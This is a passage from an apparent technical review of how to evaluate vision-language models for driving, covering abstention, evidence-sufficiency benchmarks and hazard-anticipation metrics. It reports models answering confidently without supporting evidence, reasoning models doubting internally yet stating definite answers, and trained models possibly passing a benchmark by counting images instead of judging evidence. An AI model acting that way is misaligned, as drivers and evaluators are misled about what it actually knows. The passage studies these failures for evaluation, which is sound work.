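coverage = questions answered / all questions

selective risk = wrong answers / questions answered

A developer can balance coverage and selective risk by setting a confidence threshold below which the model abstains. Plotting selective risk against coverage for different thresholds gives a risk-coverage curve.

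Suppose a well-calibrated model receives 1,000 questions about road scenes. It is 98% confident in 500 of its answers, 92% confident in 250, 80% confident in 150 and 50% confident in the last 100. Because it is well calibrated, these groups contain 10, 20, 30 and 50 wrong answers. In the last column of the table, each error has a penalty of 10 and each abstention has a penalty of 1.

| Lowest confidence at which it answers | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Total cost |
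|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50% | 10 | 2.0% | 600 |
| 92% | 75% | 30 | 4.0% | 550 |
| 80% | 90% | 60 | 6.7% | 700 |
| 50% | 100% | 110 | 11.0% | 1,100 |

The curve plots the model's error rate against coverage, the share of questions it answers. When the model answers half the questions, it gets 2% of those wrong. The error rate rises slowly over the next two points, then climbs steeply to 11% as the model starts answering questions on which it is only guessing. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat at 11%, and abstaining would reduce the number of answers without making them more reliable.

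The best point on the curve depends on the costs. If a model answers with confidence *c*, and its confidence is well calibrated, it has a probability of 1 − *c* of being wrong. When an error costs *k* and an abstention costs *a*, answering is cheaper on average if:

(1 − *c*) × *k* < *a*, which means *c* > 1 − *a*/*k*

If the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for an abstention, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 90%. The table is consistent with this, since the total penalty is lowest when the model answers at 92% confidence and above but not at 80%. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 40, the threshold would be 97.5%, and the model should answer only the first 500 questions.

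The rule fails if the model's confidence is wrong. If a model reports 92% confidence but is right only 75% of the time, its average penalty per answer is 2.5, so it should have abstained and taken a penalty of 1.

Different errors can also need different confidence thresholds. Suppose a driver asks whether anyone is on a crossing. If the penalty is 100 for a false "no" and 2 for a false "yes", the model should answer "no" only above 99% confidence, but it can answer "yes" above 50%. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) similarly treats wrongly supporting a scientific claim as worse than wrongly rejecting one. It sets no penalty for abstention. That alone would make it best never to answer, so the paper aims for the lowest selective risk at a given coverage.

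Qiu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling*, trained a small network to judge from a cabin camera, heart rate and skin conductance whether a driver is under high demand. The network is not a language model, but it can also answer or abstain. They penalized missing a driver under high demand most heavily, set separate penalties for other errors, abstentions and delay, and chose the threshold that gave the lowest total penalty on held-out data. Unsafe misses fell to about 5%, from 17.37% when the network always answered. The chosen threshold did not work equally well for every group in the data, so a single threshold may protect some drivers less than others.

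### What an abstention rate leaves out

A model that always abstains makes no errors, so an evaluator who counted only errors would consider it perfect. Its coverage is zero, and its selective risk is undefined because there are no answers to check.

Even a moderate abstention rate is weak evidence that the model abstains on the right questions. The model in the example could reach a 25% abstention rate by abstaining on any 250 questions. Its selective risk is 4% if those are the questions with the lowest confidence, but stays at about 11% if it picks them at random.

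A model can abstain often without becoming much more accurate on the questions it does answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each. It was right 63.7% of the time when it had to choose. They then let it abstain and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%.

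GPT-4o's internal confidence, for which the researchers report an AUROC of 0.90, should have allowed a much larger improvement. If that AUROC applies to these questions, keeping only the 434 most confident answers from the first round would have given a set that was at least 80% correct.

GPT-4o's confidence predicted its abstentions about ten times as strongly as the difficulty of the question or anything else the researchers tested. But the model sometimes abstained at high confidence and answered at low confidence. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. Under the threshold rule, 77% suits a task in which an error is 1/(1 − 0.77) ≈ 4.3 times as bad as an abstention. That threshold might be reasonable for trivia, but it would be far too low for the pedestrian crossing.

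Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether confidence causes abstention. While another model, Gemma 3 27B, was answering, they shifted its internal numbers towards the pattern typical of its confident or unconfident answers. Its abstention rate ranged from 7.0% with the strongest push towards confidence to 66.5% with the strongest push away from it. This is good evidence that confidence affects the decision to abstain. But abstaining far more often made the remaining answers only slightly more reliable, with selective risk (the error rate among answered questions) falling from 46.3% to 40.8%.

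Stating the threshold in the instructions controlled abstention in GPT-4o, but with the same wording Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. When the researchers tried 20 rewordings, only 13 made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. An evaluator should therefore measure whether a model follows its threshold.

All of these questions had a correct answer among the options, so the only good reason to abstain was a lack of knowledge. To test whether a model abstains when evidence is missing, an evaluator needs questions that cannot be answered from the images.

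### The same question with and without the evidence

*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* presents DriveAnswer, a benchmark by Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das. It contains 20,151 questions about 802 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. Each question has two versions with the same wording and true answer. One version includes enough images to justify the answer, so the model should give it. The other leaves out something essential, so the model should abstain.

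For example, a question may ask whether a pedestrian is moving. Frames from several moments show whether the person's position changes. From a single frame, the model cannot tell whether the pedestrian is walking or standing still with one foot forward, even if they are clearly visible.

Nguyen and colleagues split what each question requires into *evidence units*. The question about the pedestrian has two units. The images must show which pedestrian the question means, and they must show that person at different times. The researchers label each unit as supported, partial, ambiguous or unavailable, and the evidence is sufficient only if every required unit is supported. The single-frame version has insufficient evidence because one frame can't show the pedestrian at different times.

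The benchmark has seven families of questions.

| Family | Questions | What the insufficient version lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Motion: is something moving or stationary? | 6,676 | Frames from other moments |
| Spatial relation: where is one road user relative to another? | 6,098 | The view that shows how they are placed |
| Temporal relation: how does the relation between two road users change? | 2,354 | The frames that show the change |
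| Cross-view recovery: does another camera show what the first one misses? | 2,060 | The other camera's view |
| Map relation: how is a road user placed relative to a lane, crossing or walkway? | 1,451 | The view that connects it to the road layout |
| Decision: should the car proceed, slow down or stop? | 1,132 | Frames from other moments |
| Temporal recovery: does another moment show what the first frame misses? | 380 | The other moments |

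The test would be much easier if the insufficient versions always hid an object that the question refers to. In about 60% of the insufficient versions outside the decision family, all of these objects are still visible. Nguyen and colleagues calculated that a program that always knew the true answer, and abstained whenever one of these objects was not visible, would handle both versions correctly for only 37% of questions, or 44% with a stricter definition of visibility.

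A reviewer checked 120 questions and agreed that the evidence was sufficient in 117 of the sufficient versions and insufficient in 117 of the insufficient ones. In nine cases, though, the reviewer found it unclear which object the question referred to. The paper does not report how often two reviewers would have agreed, which would be useful to know because "sufficient" is partly a matter of judgement.

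The *unsupported commitment rate* is the share of versions with insufficient evidence in which the model answers anyway. The *unnecessary abstention rate* is the share of versions with sufficient evidence in which it abstains. The model gets a pair right only if it answers correctly when the evidence is sufficient and abstains when it is not, so a model that always answers or always abstains gets no pairs right. The strictest measure also requires the model to draw a box around every object the question depends on, with an IoU of at least 0.5.

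The table gives the results for five models without special training, in percentages. It covers 2,830 test questions from every family except decisions.

| | Correct with sufficient evidence | Unsupported commitment | Unnecessary abstention | Both versions right | Both right and all boxes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.31 | 30.42 | 6.54 | 44.35 | 21.55 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.81 | 50.74 | 11.77 | 17.42 | 7.49 |
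| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.44 | 55.94 | 13.18 | 13.71 | 0.04 |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.64 | 58.98 | 17.39 | 14.13 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.47 | 70.64 | 6.64 | 8.62 | 0.00 |

Gemma was the best model, but it still answered in almost a third of the cases where it should have abstained. If half of a driver's questions lacked sufficient evidence, as in this benchmark, Gemma would answer about 62% of all the questions, and about 46% of those answers would be wrong or unsupported. That second percentage would be lower in ordinary driving if the cameras usually showed enough evidence to answer.

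Qwen3-VL-8B abstained in about half of the insufficient versions, but this may not show that it could recognise missing evidence. It got only 17% of the pairs right, whereas it would have got about 27% (0.548 × 0.493) if its correct answers and correct abstentions had been independent of each other. All five models got fewer pairs right than independence would predict.

Qwen's overall abstention rate combines very different results from separate families of questions. On motion questions, it was right 83.23% of the time when the evidence was sufficient, but it abstained on only 1.71% of the insufficient versions and got 1.08% of the pairs right. On cross-view questions, it always abstained when the evidence was insufficient, but also 48% of the time when it was sufficient. An operator who asked whether a car was moving would almost always get an answer, even when the camera had not recorded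 enough to tell.

The models did even worse on the decision questions. Four of the five answered every version with insufficient evidence, and the fifth abstained in 2.48% of them. With sufficient evidence, their accuracy ranged from 6% to 63%, while a program that always recommended slowing down would have scored 77%. The reference answers are debatable because they come from fixed rules about distance and movement. They also use frames from after the moment in question, so these questions test how well a model judges a situation in hindsight.

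Requiring correct boxes cut Gemma's success rate by about half. On cross-view questions, it got 53.73% of pairs right but located every relevant object in only 2.49%. The last three models often reported correctly whether an object was present, so their near-zero box scores may have a simpler cause, such as giving coordinates in a different format from the one used for scoring. The models also drew the boxes in response to a separate request, so even accurate boxes may have been unrelated to the answer.

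### What did the models learn from training?

Nguyen and colleagues then trained Gemma and Qwen on both versions of 13,215 other questions from the same benchmark. The target was the true answer for one version and "abstain" for the other. All figures in the table are percentages.

| | Gemma before | Gemma after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with sufficient evidence | 67.31 | 81.52 | 54.81 | 84.17 |
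| Unsupported commitment | 30.42 | 0.42 | 50.74 | 1.70 |
| Unnecessary abstention | 6.54 | 2.76 | 11.77 | 1.66 |
| Both versions right | 44.35 | 81.20 | 17.42 | 82.86 |
| Both right and all boxes right | 21.55 | 42.79 | 7.49 | 39.01 |

Unnecessary abstentions fell along with unsupported answers, so the models did not improve just by becoming more cautious. When the researchers also trained the models to locate objects, the figures in the last row rose to about 62% for both. Adding a training objective that directly rewarded the difference between the two versions had no clear effect.

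The models may have reached an unsupported commitment rate of only 0.42% by detecting that the input had fewer images, without assessing what the images showed. Each model receives the camera names and time labels along with the images. The insufficient version of a motion question removes the other moments that would show movement, so a model could learn to abstain whenever a motion question has too few time labels. It could also learn to abstain on cross-view questions whenever a camera is missing.

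The results by family are consistent with this explanation. After training, both models abstained on every insufficient version in the four families that depend on extra moments or cameras. All their remaining unsupported answers were in the spatial and map families, where the number of images is probably less of a clue.

The cross-view results are particularly suspicious. Qwen got every pair right but located all the relevant objects in only 1% of them. Nguyen and colleagues accepted a cross-view question only if the second camera restored the missing evidence, so when the evidence is sufficient, the right answer is probably always that the second camera restores it. If so, a model could get a perfect score by checking whether it had received a second camera's view.

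The trained models were also poor at abstaining when they did not know the answer. On temporal relation questions with sufficient evidence, Gemma abstained only 1.6% of the time, but about 46% of its answers were wrong. It had learned to decline inputs that looked incomplete but not questions it was likely to get wrong, and a driver needs a model that does both.

The paper's checks for shortcuts do not settle this question. Before training, Gemma abstained on nearly everything when tested without images. This shows that the question text and labels did not reveal most answers to an untrained model, but the test could not detect a shortcut learned during training. Even so, the untrained Gemma answered 52% of the 29 temporal recovery questions correctly without images, which suggests that the wording of those questions hints at the answers. The visibility calculation rules out a shortcut based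 on whether the objects are visible, but not one based on counting images.

Two further tests could show whether the trained models judge the evidence or only count images. In the first, an evaluator would remove a camera that is irrelevant to the question, and a model that judges evidence should still answer. In the second, the evaluator would supply images from every camera and moment for a scene in which a lorry hides the crossing throughout. The model should abstain, but one that only counts images would answer. The second test is closer to real driving, because a car's cameras usually keep recording when something blocks the view.

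The training may still be useful. Having only a single frame is a valid reason not to judge movement, and a system with a failed camera should recognise that a view is missing. But the result does not show that the model could detect a blocked view in an otherwise complete recording.

### Detecting missing evidence and answering anyway

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tests whether models that answer without evidence fail to detect that it is missing, or detect this and answer anyway. It uses 1,404 matched pairs based on simulated videos of falling balls, tumbling dice and other moving objects. In each pair, the model can work out the answer from the first version but not from the second. In the second version, a wall may hide the result, the video may end before the dice settle, or the question may ask about something the video does not show, such as a ball of a colour that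 does not appear.

They score each model by combining accuracy with abstention:

score = accuracy × max(0, correct abstention rate − false abstention rate)

Accuracy and the false abstention rate are measured on the answerable versions, and the correct abstention rate on the unanswerable ones. A model with 70% accuracy, a 40% correct abstention rate and a 5% false abstention rate scores 0.7 × (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.245. A model that always abstains or never abstains scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1.

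The best of the 16 models scored 0.292 when the instructions did not mention abstention. When the researchers told the models to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, the best score rose to 0.568, achieved by a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro with a smaller reasoning budget. That model's correct abstention rate rose from 30% to 86%, while its accuracy hardly changed. A model that could not detect the missing evidence at all would not have improved this much. Newer models may do better without the instruction, but an evaluator should test any driving assistant with the exact instructions it will have in the car.

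Pramono and colleagues also tested whether missing evidence could be detected from the models' internal numbers. They trained a simple classifier on these numbers to separate answerable from unanswerable cases in one set of videos, then tested it on another. For Qwen3-VL-8B, its AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91, depending on the sets. The results were similar when they used only cases in which the model had wrongly given an answer. So the internal numbers often contained information about missing evidence that did not affect the reply.

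The classifier's result does not show that the model "knew" it should abstain. The classifier may partly be detecting a wall or an early ending, although this is less likely when it works on a different kind of video. The researchers also chose the best-performing layer of the network for each test, which makes the AUROC somewhat higher than it would be in use.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence that this information can affect behaviour. While Qwen processed answerable videos, researchers shifted its internal activations in the direction associated with unanswerable cases. Its abstention rate rose from 11% to 54% when the instructions allowed it to reply "I don't know", but only from 0% to 1% when they did not. The ordinary instructions seem to have blocked abstention almost completely in Qwen, but not in LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B.

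The models were generally better at rejecting an impossible question than at recognising that a video showed too little. This matters for driving because, when a driver's question can't be answered, the question will usually be reasonable but the video won't show enough. When a wall hid the result and the models weren't told they could abstain, none did so more than about 24% of the time.

These simulated scenes are simpler than real roads, and an instruction to abstain helps only if the model can tell when it is uncertain. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* (Wang and Nalisnick) found that such instructions made models much more reliable on ordinary photographs but not on galaxy classification, because the models lacked the specialised knowledge. A driving assistant might therefore abstain at a blocked crossing but misread an unfamiliar foreign road sign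 with full confidence.

This problem also occurs in text-only tests. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some were about things nobody knows, while others rested on a false premise or left out a necessary detail. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. When the researchers removed the background information from mathematics and science problems, models often invented the missing facts and gave a definite answer.

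Training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the two reasoning models compared than in similar models without that training. The reasoning models sometimes expressed doubt in their written reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem is unsolvable without saying so. One possible cause is that reasoning training rewards correct final answers but not declining, the incentive that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

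But reasoning sometimes improves abstention. In TRAPSBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained correctly in 49% of cases with reasoning and 34% without it, while the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL did worse than the ordinary one. The models in AbstentionBench are also old by now. Developers have reason to test abstention again after adding reasoning to a driving model, because they can't tell from these results whether it will get better or worse.

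### Should the model abstain or give a probability?

All of these benchmarks assume that a model should abstain when the evidence is insufficient. This is debatable, because the model could estimate a probability instead. Suppose a lorry hides a crossing, and crossings like this one are empty 97% of the time. If the driver asks whether the crossing is clear, the model could say that it cannot see the crossing or that there is a 97% chance that it is clear.

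The case for abstention is that the driver is asking about this crossing, and the camera shows only a lorry. A figure based on other crossings may sound like a report of what the camera shows, so the driver might continue when they would otherwise have slowed down to look. The 97% could be perfectly calibrated over thousands of crossings and still be the same whether this one was empty or had a child on it, so it would be least useful in the rare cases when someone is on the crossing.

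*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* compares a model's stated confidence to the testimony of a witness, whose word carries weight because of what they saw. The paper argues that calibration alone does not justify trusting the model. The model's confidence should also be based on reasons and change when something undermines them, such as a lorry moving in front of the camera.

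One argument for giving a probability instead of abstaining is that the driver has to act either way, and a refusal withholds information that could help them decide. Experienced drivers act on uncertain information all the time. They slow down beside a parked ice-cream van before they see a child, and they assume that a car in a moving lane of traffic is moving even if they only glance at it. If a model had to abstain whenever the images did not settle the question, it could never warn that a child might step out from behind a bus. A probability also lets each operator choose a threshold that suits the situation instead of having to accept the developer's.

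The threshold rule does not resolve this disagreement, because it does not depend on whether the probability came from the image or from general experience. If an error is 10 times as bad as an abstention, the threshold is 90%, so by this rule the model should answer that the crossing is clear, since its probability is 97%. If an error is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 99% and the model should abstain.

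The right response depends partly on what the operator asks for. A model asked to observe what is on a crossing now should make clear when it can't see the crossing, while a model asked to predict whether a car will pull out can appropriately give a probability. An answer can also do both. "I can't see the crossing. Crossings like this are usually clear" reports the missing evidence and still gives the driver the information. For a driver about to cross, though, it is probably safer to hear only the first sentence.

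In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if it communicates uncertainty or answers only part of the question, so that two-part reply would probably count. DriveAnswer requires the model to choose from a fixed set of labels, one of which is "abstain", so the model could not answer "probably moving, 90%". Evaluators using the two benchmarks could therefore report different abstention rates for the same behaviour.

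An evaluator could test both abilities on DriveAnswer, because it contains the true answer even for the versions with insufficient evidence. The evaluator could ask the model whether the images show enough to answer the question and, separately, how probable each answer is. The first reply would show whether the model detects missing evidence, and the second would show whether its guesses are well calibrated when evidence is missing. An average over all questions could hide poor calibration on these versions.

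### Declining a whole subject

A system may also decline because a question is outside its scope. As of July 2026, the Gemini assistant in Waymo's driverless taxis has no access to real-time driving data, so it has no basis for explaining why the car has just braked. Declining to explain would be right, but it would not show whether the assistant can judge whether it has enough evidence, because it would have to decline however well the car could see the road.

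An evaluator should record refusals because a topic is out of scope separately from abstentions due to missing evidence. Counting them together could make an assistant seem careful about driving when it only declines to discuss it. The evaluator should also test whether such an assistant still declines when a passenger rewords the question. For example, it might decline to explain why the car braked but agree when the passenger asks, "There was a cyclist, wasn't there?" That answer would be unsupported even if there had been a cyclist.

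## How should predictions of hazards be scored?

An evaluator can check a model's answer about whether a light is green against the same image, but a warning that a cyclist may pull out is about something that has not happened and usually won't. The warning also becomes less useful the later it comes. A score for anticipation therefore has to account for how rare hazards are, how early warnings come, and the possibility that a good warning prevents the event it predicts.

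### Most warnings of rare events are false

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 driving clips contains a hazard. A model detects 90% of the hazards and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other clips. The table shows the results for 100,000 clips.

| | Hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| No warning | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 warnings, about 1.8%, are true. This share is the model's *precision*. On a test set where half the clips contain a hazard, the same model would have a precision of 95%. For half of its warnings to be true on the road, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%.

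Hazards are usually far more common in test sets than on the road. The dashcam company Nexar published 1,500 videos, which *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) breaks down into 400 collisions, 350 near-collisions and 750 clips of normal driving. This mix makes sense for comparing models, since if 1 in 1,000 clips contained an event, finding 750 events would take 750,000 clips. But evaluators have to calculate precision on the road from the detection rate, the false alarm rate and an estimate of how common hazards are.

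A false alarm rate is also hard to interpret without the clip length. With five-second clips, a 5% rate produces 36 false alarms an hour. If the model decides once a second, the same rate produces 180, although the driver might receive several in a row as one alert. Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction*, consider more than one false alarm a minute unacceptable because it would disturb the driver.

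### Average precision and lead time

*Average precision* measures how well a model ranks hazards above ordinary driving. The evaluator sorts the clips by the model's hazard score, highest first, and works down the list. At each real hazard, the evaluator notes the precision so far, and then averages these figures:

average precision = (1 / number of hazards) × Σ (precision at each hazard)

If only the first and third of five ranked clips contain hazards, the precision is 1/1 at the first clip and 2/3 at the third, so the average precision is 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores roughly the share of clips that contain a hazard.

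A poor model can therefore score well on a set full of hazards, as in BD-HazardVLM. *BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025) tested an older accident predictor, DSTA, on several datasets. On Nexar's test videos, half of which contain a hazard, DSTA's average precision was 0.53. On DoTA, where 327 of the 367 clips contain one, it was 0.92. Its AUROC, which does not depend on the share of clips with hazards, was 0.54 on Nexar and 0.55 on DoTA, barely better than chance.

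Neither measure shows how early a model warns. Most papers therefore add the *mean lead time*, the average time between a model's first alarm and the event. A program that warns constantly has the longest possible lead time, because its first alarm comes in the first frame of every clip. The table compares Goldshmidt and colleagues' own models, BADAS-Open and BADAS1.0, with three others on Nexar's videos. None of the five is a language model.

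| | AUROC | Mean lead time |
|---|---|---|
| DSTA | 0.54 | 9.8 s |
| UString | 0.48 | 9.1 s |
| Rule-based collision warning | 0.64 | 8.7 s |
| BADAS-Open | 0.88 | 4.9 s |
| BADAS1.0 | 0.91 | 3.9 s |

The two models that could not distinguish dangerous clips from safe ones had the longest lead times. Goldshmidt and colleagues call lead times of nine or ten seconds physically implausible. They had ten people trained in defensive driving mark when they would start to react in 726 events. The median mark was 1.70 seconds before the collision, and 90% were between 0.70 and 3.47 seconds before it.

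By that standard, the BADAS models' lead times look too long as well. Goldshmidt and colleagues also trained versions to predict a collision within 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds. The mean lead times of these versions were 3.1, 3.9 and 4.6 seconds respectively, so on average the first alarm came earlier than the model was meant to predict a collision. Some of these alarms were probably false ones that happened to precede a crash.

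Mean lead time also usually leaves out the hazards a model misses, so a model that detects only slowly developing hazards can have a long average. Evaluators can correct for this by measuring *lead time at fixed recall*, where recall is the share of hazards detected. They set each model's threshold so that it detects, say, 80% of hazards, and then compare lead times. They also have to limit false alarms, because a program that warned at the start of a random 80% of clips would get 80% recall with the longest possible lead time, but would also warn in 80% of the safe clips.

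Zhao and colleagues set such a limit. They also ignore alarms that come before the point where annotators marked the first visible sign of danger, and they give a missed accident a lead time of zero. The table shows the results for their model, which is also not a language model, on the CAP dataset. Recall is averaged over all thresholds within the limit.

| Highest false alarm rate allowed | Recall 0.5 s ahead | Recall 1 s ahead | Recall 1.5 s ahead | Mean lead time |
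|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 94% | 84% | 72% | 1.59 s |
| 10% | 67% | 40% | 21% | 0.86 s |
| 1% | 34% | 9% | 2% | 0.44 s |

Under the strictest limit on false alarms, the model rarely detected an accident more than half a second ahead. At 50 km/h, a car travels about six metres in 0.44 seconds. Even this limit may be too generous. The test used half-second segments of safe driving, so if every segment were a separate decision, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 72 false alarms an hour.

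Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, score the overlap in time between warnings and hazards instead. If a hazard lasts from second 10 to second 14 of a clip, and the model warns from second 12 to second 16, the warning and the hazard overlap for two of the six seconds they cover together, which gives a score of 0.33. Greer and colleagues calculate the same figure for the periods when the model should stay quiet and combine the two. A program that always warns gets zero for the quiet periods, so its combined score is low. But a warning from second 8 to second 12 would get the same score as the one in the example, although only this earlier warning gives the driver time to prepare.

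### Checking "30% within three seconds"

A forecast needs a time limit so that it can be checked. Suppose a model outputs "30% chance that a car pulls out within three seconds" on 200 occasions. If the model is well calibrated, a car pulls out within three seconds on about 60 of them. Now suppose a car does so on only 30 occasions, and on another 30 it pulls out three to six seconds after the forecast. The 30% matches how often a car pulled out within six seconds, but it is double the rate for three seconds.

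An evaluator should therefore measure calibration separately for each period, or *horizon*. The forecasts should also be consistent across horizons. A model can't reasonably give a 40% chance of a collision within two seconds and a 30% chance within five, because the five seconds include the first two. Comparing the model's Brier score with that of a constant forecast is especially important for rare events. If an event occurs in 1 of 1,000 clips, always forecasting 0% scores 0.001, where 0 is perfect.

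Zhao and colleagues' model produces a score for each tenth of a second up to two seconds ahead, which would suit this kind of test. They describe its output as well calibrated but report no measure of calibration, and their training method makes good calibration unlikely. They gave ten times as much weight to the moment of the accident as to other moments. With that weighting, the score that minimizes the expected training loss for an event with probability *p* is 10*p* / (10*p* + 1 − *p*), so an event with a 1% chance gets a score of about 9%. They also trained the model only on videos that contain accidents.

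The mix of clips in a test set also distorts forecasts. Suppose half the clips in a test set contain a hazard, and a model that is well calibrated on that set gives one clip a 90% chance of containing one, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 in 1,000 clips on the road contains a hazard, the odds for a similar clip there are 9 to 999, a chance of about 0.9%. This calculation assumes that hazards and ordinary driving look the same on the road as in the test set, which is rarely exactly true.

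A single outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong unless the forecast was 0% or 100%. A car with a 30% chance of pulling out will stay where it is 70% of the time. An evaluator therefore needs a group of similar forecasts, and the group has to be large for rare events. If a model correctly gives each of 1,000 clips a 0.1% chance of containing a collision, there is a 37% chance that no collision appears in any of them.

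Because crashes are rare, evaluators often count near misses too. Goldshmidt and colleagues treat a near-collision, in which the driver avoided a crash by an emergency manoeuvre, as an event that the model should have predicted. Others use measurements that stand in for crashes. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025) lists several. The best known is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A gap of 20 metres closing at 10 metres a second gives a time to collision of two seconds.

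Near misses are more common than crashes, but a model that predicts them well may still predict crashes poorly, so an evaluator should report the two separately. Whether a situation becomes a near miss depends partly on the driver. An attentive driver slows early, so no near miss is recorded, while a nervous one may brake hard for no reason. Time to collision also requires a visible object, so it can't measure the risk from a child hidden behind a bus.

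### How well do language models anticipate?

A test meant to measure anticipation can easily measure recognition instead. If a clip shows a child stepping into the road, a model that warns of the child has only described the scene. In *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, which introduces the PR-Reasoner method, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) avoid this by ending each clip before the hazard is visible.

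The dataset has 523 scenarios. In each, a visible clue hints at a hidden danger, such as a car ahead braking for an obstacle the camera can't yet see. The median time between the clue appearing and the hazard coming into view is 1.63 seconds. The model receives five frames covering two seconds and has to describe the scene, identify the clue, infer the danger and recommend an action. Another language model, Qwen-VL-max, scores the answers against a reference based on experts' account of what happened.

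Liu and colleagues tested seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, before and after training them on other scenarios and on general driving questions. The table shows three of these models. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| | Danger inferred | No unsupported dangers | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.04 → 0.26 | 0.60 → 0.81 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.27 → 0.45 | 0.09 → 0.16 | 0.27 → 0.81 |
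| InternVL3.5-1B | 0.26 → 0.27 | 0.05 → 0.03 | 0.33 → 0.79 |

The recommended actions improved much more than the inferences. InternVL3.5-1B, for example, became far better at choosing what to do but hardly improved at working out why. Every scenario contains a hazard, so a model could learn to recommend slowing down in all of them. Adding clips in which a car brakes for an ordinary reason, such as a traffic light, would show whether the models had learned to distinguish hazards from routine braking. With only about 78 test scenarios, the margins of error for the first column are around 0.1 after training, so Qwen's gain there could easily be due to chance.

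The test also compares the model's inference with the one danger that followed. If a car ahead brakes and the model infers a pedestrian, but the cause was a fallen box, the model loses marks even if a pedestrian was more likely. A list of possible dangers with a probability for each would allow a fairer test.

Speed is another problem. The trained Qwen model took 2.35 seconds to write its full answer on a data-centre processor. The median time before the hazard came into view was 1.63 seconds, so in at least half of the scenarios a driver could have seen the hazard before the answer was complete.

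*Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, workshop at the computer vision conference CVPR, June 2026) presents FutureVQA, a benchmark that tests predictions about the future more generally. It has about 2,700 questions written by people. For each question, the model receives five seconds of video and chooses among four answers about the scene 1 to 12 seconds later.

Chang and colleagues first gave the models the future frame, so they didn't need to predict it, and repeated each question with the options in a different order. GPT-4o answered 76.2% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but only 66.1% correctly in every round. Chang and colleagues attribute most of the drop to guessing, and the scores support this. If GPT-4o could answer 68% of the questions and guessed the rest, it would score 76% on one attempt and 68% when all four answers had to be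 correct.

The next table shows how often models were right in every round, first when given the future frame and then when they had to predict. FutureAgent is Chang and colleagues' model, trained to predict its own descriptions of later frames.

| | Future frame shown | 1 s ahead | 4 s ahead | 12 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.1% | 59.1% | 41.1% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1% | 61.9% | 49.5% | 40.7% |
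| LLaVA-Video | 58.1% | 53.7% | 46.5% | 43.4% |
| FutureAgent | 64.0% | 60.8% | 50.7% | 43.6% |

GPT-4o was better than LLaVA-Video at reading the future frame but much worse at predicting 12 seconds ahead, so a test of recognition can't replace a test of anticipation. Scores fall as models predict further ahead, and some of that decline must be unavoidable, because nobody can be sure what a junction will look like in 12 seconds. People who saw the same five seconds of footage would also get worse, and their scores would show how much of the decline is avoidable. FutureVQA also requires one answer rather than a probability, so its scores can't distinguish a sensible estimate that turned out wrong from a bad one. The commercial models in the test are now old, and current ones may do better.

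Neither of these tests requires a model to decide when to warn. *Observe Before You Alert* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026) presents VLAlert, which makes this decision once a second from dashcam video. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B writes short notes on the scene, such as "lead truck brakes hard, gap closing fast." Small networks then use the model's internal representations of these notes to choose between staying silent, observing and alerting. Observing postpones the warning and changes which frames the model receives next.

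Wang and colleagues tested VLAlert on 11,149 one-second decisions from 1,219 videos, 794 of which contained a hazard. They counted an alert as correct if it came in the last five seconds before the event. VLAlert's AUROC was 0.69, the best of the six systems, but its precision was only 18.8%. Working back from their figures, an alert would have been correct in about 12% of the seconds, and VLAlert gave one in about 70% of these and 40% of the others. A filter that requires two alerts in a row would reduce the number the driver hears. On ordinary roads, though, an alert would be correct in far fewer than 12% of seconds.

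They also propose a single score for usefulness to drivers, which multiplies four figures and takes the fourth root:

utility = (ranking × share of hazardous videos with an alert × precision × timing)^(1/4)

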